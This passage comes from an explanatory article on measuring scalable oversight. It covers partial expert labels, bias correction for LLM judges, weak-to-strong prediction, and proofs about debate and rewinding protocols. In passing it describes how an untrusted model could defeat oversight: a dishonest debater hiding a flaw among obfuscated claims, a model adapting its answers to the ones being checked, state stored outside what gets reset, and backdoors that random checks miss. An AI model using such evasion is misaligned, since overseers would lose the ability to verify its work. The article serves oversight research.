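The estimate is correct on average, but it is noisier than one from ordinary labels because random error in q is multiplied by K − 1. With n ordinary labels, the variance of the estimated accuracy is A(1 − A)/n. With n partial labels, it is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n. For a model that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, 300 ordinary labels give a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, and 300 partial labels give 5.2. Matching the variance of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many partial labels. The table shows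 how many partial labels give the same variance as 100 ordinary ones.

| Model's accuracy | Four possible answers | Ten possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1,700 |
| 70% | 386 | 1,243 |
| 90% | 322 | 989 |

The most important assumption is that the experts are right about their own fields. Suppose 5% of the partial labels rule out the true answer by mistake, regardless of what the model answered. The estimate for the 70% model falls to 61%, whereas the same share of random mistakes in ordinary labels would lower it only to 67%. Mistakes shared by a whole field, such as the old belief about ulcers, are worse because they count against the model where it is right and the experts are wrong.

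The researchers must also choose the expert at random. If they send each question to the specialist who seems most relevant, the ruled-out answers will tend to be the plausible ones, which a mistaken model is more likely to give, so the estimate will be too low. The possible answers must also include the right one, and the fields must not overlap. These conditions may not hold in debugging, where Yin and colleagues suggest using the method by having each engineer say whether a fault is not in their own component. Some faults arise only when two components interact, and every engineer may then truthfully say that the fault is not in theirs.

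Yin and colleagues generated the partial labels from existing answer keys, so the simulated experts never made a mistake. On MMLU-Pro, a small GPT-5 model scored 78.0% on the full answer key. Estimates from 300 partial labels averaged 77.0% over three runs, but the standard deviation between runs was 12.5 points. With enough partial labels to match the variance of 300 ordinary ones, the standard deviation was about two points and the average was 75.7%. Combining ordinary and partial labels worked best, reducing the estimated standard error from 2.4 points with ordinary labels alone to 1.8.

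These experiments support the arithmetic, but they do not show how accurately real specialists would rule answers out. One could also object that the method needs an oracle after all, because if every expert can recognise the right answer when it falls within their field, asking all of them the same question will reveal it. The method would then rely on an oracle whose knowledge is spread over many people, but it would still be valuable when no single person could check the work.

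### A few expensive labels

If experts can fully check a small number of cases, a developer can have a model judge the rest and use the experts' verdicts to correct its bias. Suppose the model judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts check a random 100 and find 70 right, but the judge had approved 82 of those 100. The judge's approval rate is about 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate is that 68% of the answers are right.

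Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how many expert labels such corrections can save. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the oracle's. Even unlimited verdicts from the judge are worth no more than multiplying the number of oracle labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the judge agrees with the oracle at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most two. A developer who would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge therefore needs at least 500 with such a judge. This case matters most for oversight, because the newest model is often better than any available judge.

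A high agreement rate can mean little, which makes the limit less surprising. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves everything agrees with the oracle 90% of the time and provides no information about which answers are wrong. Out of 100 answers, a much better judge might reject all ten wrong ones and ten of the 90 right ones. It also agrees with the oracle 90% of the time, but its verdicts multiply the value of the expert labels by 1.8.

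Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for several judges on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, this factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below two. The limit can also be higher when judging a task is much easier than doing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the factor can reach four. In their experiments, grouping similar questions before sampling rarely more than doubled the value of the labels.

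Without a correction, a judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge would answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets the same 80 right and five more, while model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge marks every answer that differs from its own as wrong, X scores 95 and Y scores 85, although X answered only 85 correctly and Y answered 95. A correction measured on one model's answers may not fit another's, which is why *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) considers comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for a single model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of true and false approvals into the estimate and allows them to vary between kinds of output, but someone still has to determine those rates.

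All these corrections depend on a random sample of the target tasks. If experts can check only the shorter programs, they can correct the judge's scores for those, but the developer still has to argue that the same correction applies to long ones. A small sample can also miss rare failures. If experts check 300 programs and find no backdoor, as many as 1% of the programs could still contain one. A few hundred labels are also usually too few to train a ceiling model, so the developer still can't calculate PGR. Another proposal is to test oversight on the deployment tasks themselves, by having a model cause harmless stand-in failures that people can check and seeing whether the overseers notice them.

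### Predicting the result from internal activity

A developer choosing among several weak supervisors may want to know which would train the best student before collecting any labels for the task. The formula from *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is meant to predict this from the models' internal activity while they process unlabelled examples.

Some patterns in the examples are easy to learn from a model's internal activity and others are not. The formula measures what the strong model could learn that the weak one could not. The weak model's labels leave these patterns out, so the student misses something that the ceiling model would have learned from true labels. The measure is

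‖P_s (I − P_w)‖

Here P_w keeps the patterns the weak model can learn, and I − P_w keeps the rest. P_s then keeps the part of the rest that the strong model can learn. The double bars stand for the largest fraction of any pattern that survives both steps. The measure lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value predicts a larger gap between the student and the ceiling model.

The researchers tested the formula by keeping the strong model fixed and changing its supervisor. They used 150 small models to supervise a chemistry model and tested about 50 language models on ethics, science, product reviews and reading comprehension. They compared the ranking of the predictions with the ranking of the students' errors, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the two rankings are identical.

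The formula did quite well. In the experiment closest to ordinary weak-to-strong training, 28 small language models supervised Qwen-7B on three datasets, and the correlation was about 0.6 even with the worst choice of settings. On two ethics datasets, the researchers chose the settings using half of the supervisors and tested them on the other half. Over 20 random splits, the correlations averaged 0.89 and 0.67. The formula also worked among smaller supervisors whose size was a poor guide to how well they taught.

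These correlations are high enough to help a developer choose a supervisor, but they don't show how accurate the student will be. Even the supervisor that ranks first could produce a student that is wrong half the time. Choosing the formula's settings also requires true labels, although the researchers expect a small number to be enough.

More fundamentally, the formula depends only on which patterns the models can learn, regardless of which ones matter for the right answer. It would give the same value in Li and Cai's two worlds, which differ only in the right answers, although weak supervision helps in just one of them. It may work in practice because the right answers in ordinary datasets tend to follow prominent patterns, but a developer would have to assume that this also holds in the target domain. The formula also requires the supervisor's internal activity as an input, which is unavailable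 if the real supervisor is a person.

### What proofs about debate assume

Researchers can also try to prove that an oversight method works. In most of these proofs, a large task is a set of instructions that calls for many small judgements, such as whether one clause of a contract is acceptable. A person could make any one of these judgements but not all of them. Researchers call the source of these judgements an oracle, but unlike the oracle in an experiment, it cannot directly give the answer to the whole task.

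In a debate of this kind, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to challenge, until a person can settle what remains. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into many hard claims. One of them must be false, but neither debater can find it. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in earlier experiments with people. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different procedure:

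1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the procedure with that claim until a person can judge it.

If the prover has hidden a flaw where neither side can find it, the estimator can give the claims low probabilities, and the prover can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable. By the main theorem, an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover has a stable argument made of claims it can solve. The theorem also shows that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, without using much more computation than the prover does.

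An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its claims do not greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 independent claims are all true. If the estimator lowers the probability of each claim from 100% to 99.9%, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 37%. The argument is therefore unstable, and the estimator could defeat it even if every claim were true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the procedure needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because it rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are correct. For some tasks, however, every argument the prover can find may be unstable, and then the method will reject correct answers.

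The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it, and the current version is from July 2026. People therefore have to check proofs too, although an error in a proof is easier to find than an error in an assumption about future models.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, the right incentives for both, and at least one that tells the truth. They study protocols with a single untrusted model instead. No efficient protocol of this kind can work for every task, because if the result depends on each of a million small judgements, the person checking it has to check them all.

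The first result avoids this problem by assuming that the task is robust, meaning that the result stays the same even if a small share of the judgements are wrong. To support a false result, the model must falsify more than that share. If that means more than 10% of a million judgements, a person who checks 50 at random has at most about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing every false one. The protocol must also stop the model from changing its answers once it sees which ones the person will check, and most of the mathematics deals with this. A second result replaces robustness with the assumption that the source of the judgements has a simple algebraic form, which researchers can arrange for a database but probably not for human opinion.

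Robustness is plausible for a verdict that combines many opinions, such as whether most of the clauses in a contract are fair. It fails for the most important question about the million-line program, which is whether the program is safe. A backdoor may depend on a single line, so one false judgement can turn "unsafe" into "safe", and checking lines at random would almost certainly miss that line.

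Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, keep the robustness assumption but make checking more efficient. Developers can save a model's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The restored model has no record of the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it. The protocol accepts a false result with probability at most one third, and developers can make this probability as small as they want by repeating the protocol. The guarantee fails if the model can store information anywhere that the developers don't also reset, which an agent with access to files or the internet could easily do.

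The protocol was tested on images of handwritten digits. The small judgements came from a simple classifier that was given six pixels of an image at a time and was 59.4% accurate. The protocol had to establish whether most of the classifier's verdicts supported a given digit. There were about 67 million verdicts per image, but the classifier needed to be run only about 80 times.

This guarantees that a majority of the classifier's verdicts supported the digit, but not that the digit was right. Guan and colleagues had selected images on which the majority was correct and fairly large. The debate theorem has the same limitation, because it takes the person's small judgements as given. If people are systematically wrong about some kind of small question, even a protocol that works perfectly will reliably produce the wrong result. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, invented errors fooled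 the weak judge, which gives some reason for concern.

A theorem holds in every domain where its assumptions are true, however hard the task is and whether or not anyone can check the result, so unlike a PGR it does not need to transfer from a test domain. The developer instead has to ask whether those assumptions are true of the target task, whether training will produce models that play the protocol as well as the proof requires, and whether people judge the small questions correctly.

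A developer who suspects that a verdict depends on a single judgement can look for that judgement, and experts can often check the small questions within a task even when nobody can check the whole task. But to measure how often people answer such questions correctly, researchers need small questions with known answers. They must then argue that these resemble the questions that arise when a capable model chooses how to divide the task.
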